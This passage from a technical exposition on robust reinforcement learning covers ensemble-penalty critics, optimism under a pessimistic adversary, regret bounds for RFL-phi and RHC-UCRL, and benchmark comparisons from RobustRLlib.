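$$Q_i(\hat s,\hat a)-\kappa\,u(\hat s,\hat a)$$

where $u$ is the standard deviation of the critics' estimates and $\kappa$ is a weight. The *RobustRLlib* version has ten critics, and on Hopper $\kappa$ falls from 2 to 0.1 during training. A standard deviation of 0.5 thus lowers the target by 1 at first and by 0.05 at the end.

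The penalty depends on disagreement among the ten critics, so it misses errors that they all share. RORL's smoothing resembles the SA penalty, but it doesn't make the critics' values a lower bound on the return under attack.

### Optimism about what the agent can still learn

An agent that can explore has a reason to raise its value estimates where data are missing, rather than lower them. Suppose a familiar route has a worst-case value of 5, and an unfamiliar one is worth somewhere between 2 and 8. A doubly pessimistic agent values the unfamiliar route at 2, so it never tries it. An optimistic agent tries it because it might be worth 8. If the route turns out to be worse than the familiar one, the new data lower the estimate and the agent goes back.

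The agent stays pessimistic about the adversary, because more data won't make the adversary weaker. Its estimate of a policy's worst-case value becomes

$$\sup_{P\in\hat{\mathcal{P}}}\;\inf_{\tilde P\in\Phi(P)}V^\pi(s_1;\tilde P)$$

In the example with a prize of 10, this gives 8 instead of 6, while the true worst-case value is still 7. Simpler methods get a similar effect by adding a bonus to the robust value of rarely tried actions. Either way, the overestimate shrinks as data accumulate.

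Researchers measure the cost of learning by regret, the total shortfall in worst-case value over $K$ episodes:

$$\text{Regret}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[W(\pi^*)-W(\pi_k)\big]$$

If regret grows more slowly than $K$, the average shortfall approaches zero. But the agent collects its data in the nominal environment, and the worst case may depend on states that rarely occur there. If the adversary can send the agent to states that never occur there, learning may take exponentially many samples. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2025) therefore assumes that the adversary can only change the probabilities of outcomes that are already possible.

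### Optimism over a set of value functions

Ghosh and colleagues' algorithm, RFL-$\phi$, works with any suitable class of value functions. A bonus for each state and action would be impractical in a large problem, so the algorithm keeps the set of all functions in the class that fit the data well. In each episode it takes the following steps:

1. From this set, pick the function that predicts the highest worst-case return from the starting state.
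2. Play one episode in the nominal environment, always taking the action that this function rates highest.
3. Add the new data, and discard functions whose squared robust Bellman error exceeds the lowest achievable one by more than a tolerance.

The algorithm again replaces the minimum over dynamics in the robust targets with a formula based on averages under the nominal dynamics. It learns one function that gives the auxiliary variables, such as the caps $\lambda$, for all states and actions.

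The regret bound is of order

$$\sqrt{d\,H^2B^2K}$$

apart from logarithms and the error of the auxiliary function. $B$ limits the size of the terms in the reformulated backup, and $d$ is the robust Bellman–Eluder dimension. This dimension counts how many times in a row the agent can visit a new mix of states and actions and discover a Bellman error that the earlier mixes hardly revealed. It can be small even when there are very many states, because a single error pattern may show up in all of them.

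The main assumption is completeness, meaning that the robust backup of any function in the class is also in the class. This rules out the projection problem. The two-state example violates completeness because a backup gives both states the same value, while the class contains only pairs of the form $\theta$ and $2\theta$. Ghosh and colleagues also assume that the auxiliary functions can closely approximate the best ones.

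Parts of the printed results look wrong. For adversaries limited by KL divergence, the stated number of samples is proportional to $\rho^2$, so it falls to zero as the adversary's budget does, even though the problem then becomes ordinary learning, which still needs data. The theorem also adds the error of the auxiliary function only once, although a backup that stays wrong would presumably reduce reward in every episode.

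The experiments don't test the optimistic part. On CartPole, Ghosh and colleagues trained neural networks for 500 episodes and explored by taking random actions, without a set of plausible functions. When they changed the pole's length to between 25 and 200 per cent of normal, the robust agent scored close to the maximum of 500, while the best non-robust agent scored between about 330 and 480. The robust agent also did better with weaker motors and random actions, but they chose its settings separately for each type of change. For $\rho=0.5$ and 500-step episodes, the regret bound would become informative only after at least a million episodes, if we ignore constants and logarithms.

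### An optimistic agent and a pessimistic adversary

A set of allowed probabilities is a poor description of another driver who reacts to what the agent does. Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, treat the adversary as a second player with its own action $\bar a$:

$$s_{h+1}=f(s_h,a_h,\bar a_h)+\omega_h$$

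where $f$ is unknown and $\omega_h$ is noise. During training, their algorithm, RHC-UCRL, chooses both players' policies and observes both actions. It learns a model that predicts the next state and how uncertain the prediction is. If the model predicts that a gust will push a drone 2 metres off course, give or take 0.5, the optimistic estimate can assume 1.5 metres and the pessimistic one 2.5.

The agent plans for the worst adversary under the optimistic model. The adversary then chooses its most damaging policy under the pessimistic model, and the two play an episode. Leaving aside the safety limit, write $J^{o}$ and $J^{p}$ for the two estimates and $(\pi_t,\bar\pi_t)$ for the pair in episode $t$. If the true dynamics lie within the model's stated uncertainty,

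$$W(\pi^*)\le\min_{\bar\pi}J^{o}(\pi_t,\bar\pi)\le J^{o}(\pi_t,\bar\pi_t),\qquad W(\pi_t)\ge\min_{\bar\pi}J^{p}(\pi_t,\bar\pi)=J^{p}(\pi_t,\bar\pi_t)$$

The regret of the episode is therefore at most $J^{o}(\pi_t,\bar\pi_t)-J^{p}(\pi_t,\bar\pi_t)$. This difference is the model's uncertainty about the policy pair used in the episode, so the episode supplies data that can reduce it. If the agent faced a weaker adversary instead, its value estimates against the stronger one could remain wrong.

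RHC-UCRL adds the safety requirement that a second score stay above a threshold $b$ against every adversary. The attack that reduces the reward most may differ from the one that lowers the second score most. For example, a headwind slows the drone, while a crosswind pushes it into a wall. Ganguly and colleagues show that the usual method of adding the two scores with an adjustable weight fails because of this difference. They instead subtract a large penalty only when the second score is below $b$.

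The regret over $T$ episodes is of order

$$L\,\beta_T^{H}\,C^{H}H^{1.5}\sqrt{T\,\Gamma_T},\qquad C=(1+L_f+2L_\sigma)\sqrt{1+L_\pi^2+L_{\bar\pi}^2}$$

where $\Gamma_T$ measures how hard the dynamics are to learn and $\beta_T$ scales the model's uncertainty. The constants $L_f$, $L_\sigma$, $L_\pi$ and $L_{\bar\pi}$ limit how fast the dynamics, the uncertainty and the two policies change from state to state, and $L$ does the same for the rewards and the penalty. The bound on total safety violation has the same form. Both grow exponentially with the length of an episode, because a small prediction error can grow at every step. If the four constants in $C$ are all 1, $C^{10}$ is already about 255 million.

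The guarantee also requires the model's uncertainty estimates to be correct everywhere, which the neural networks in the experiments don't ensure. And the agent is optimistic about safety as well as reward, so it may break the safety limit while it learns, although the theorem bounds the total violation.

Ganguly and colleagues compared RHC-UCRL with RH-UCRL, an earlier method without the safety requirement, on CartPole and Pendulum. On CartPole, RHC-UCRL scored close to 500 after about 4,000 episodes and stayed within its cost limit, while RH-UCRL exceeded that limit from about episode 1,000. On Pendulum, RH-UCRL earned more reward but remained unsafe. These results support including the safety requirement. Both methods combine optimism with a pessimistic adversary, so the comparison doesn't test that combination.

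### Running robust methods side by side

*RobustRLlib*, released in October 2026, trains 17 robust and 6 standard algorithms and tests them under 273 changes to their tasks, such as different gravity, noisy sensors and delayed actions. Of the methods in this section, it includes only RFQI and RORL.

The main comparison covers 14 robust and 6 standard algorithms under 220 of these changes. On a scale where 0 usually represents a random policy and 100 a strong reference score, the robust algorithms scored 10.3 points higher on average under the mildest changes and 5.1 points higher under the strongest. Both groups' scores fell as the changes became stronger.

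Offline methods gained less. The two groups of online methods scored 5.5 and 6.6 points above the ordinary algorithms they were built on. Offline methods based on generative models of the dynamics gained 2.5 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.3 to 4.9. The benchmark's researchers suggest that fixed datasets lack the situations that the changes produce, and that the cautious value estimates used in offline methods leave less room for improvement.

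The benchmark includes no standard counterpart to RFQI or RORL, so their individual gains are unknown. Together with a third offline method that changes the learning rule, they scored 2.9 points above the average of all standard algorithms. The methods based on generative models scored 9.8 points above that average and also did best among offline methods when the dynamics changed. These results don't favour RFQI's explicit worst-case backup, but the generative methods started from a stronger base algorithm, and RFQI's adversary was very strong, with $\rho$ between 0.3 and 0.5. By the argument above, $\rho=0.5$ can limit differences in value to about two steps' worth of reward, which leaves the agent little reason to plan ahead.

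A method's intended purpose didn't reliably predict where it would do well. RORL is designed to handle altered observations, but the researchers chose it as the strongest offline robust algorithm for a test that combined changes to physics, timing, and sensors or actions. Its score and that of the strongest online algorithm, a version of ATLA with the SA penalty, both fell below half of their nominal levels. RORL also had the advantage of more training on several tasks, with 3 million updates where most offline methods had 1 million.

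Most of these tests apply fixed or random changes instead of searching for the most damaging ones, so the scores are optimistic estimates of worst-case performance. The scores also can't show whether RFQI's lower values were needlessly cautious or appropriate for an adversary the benchmark didn't include.
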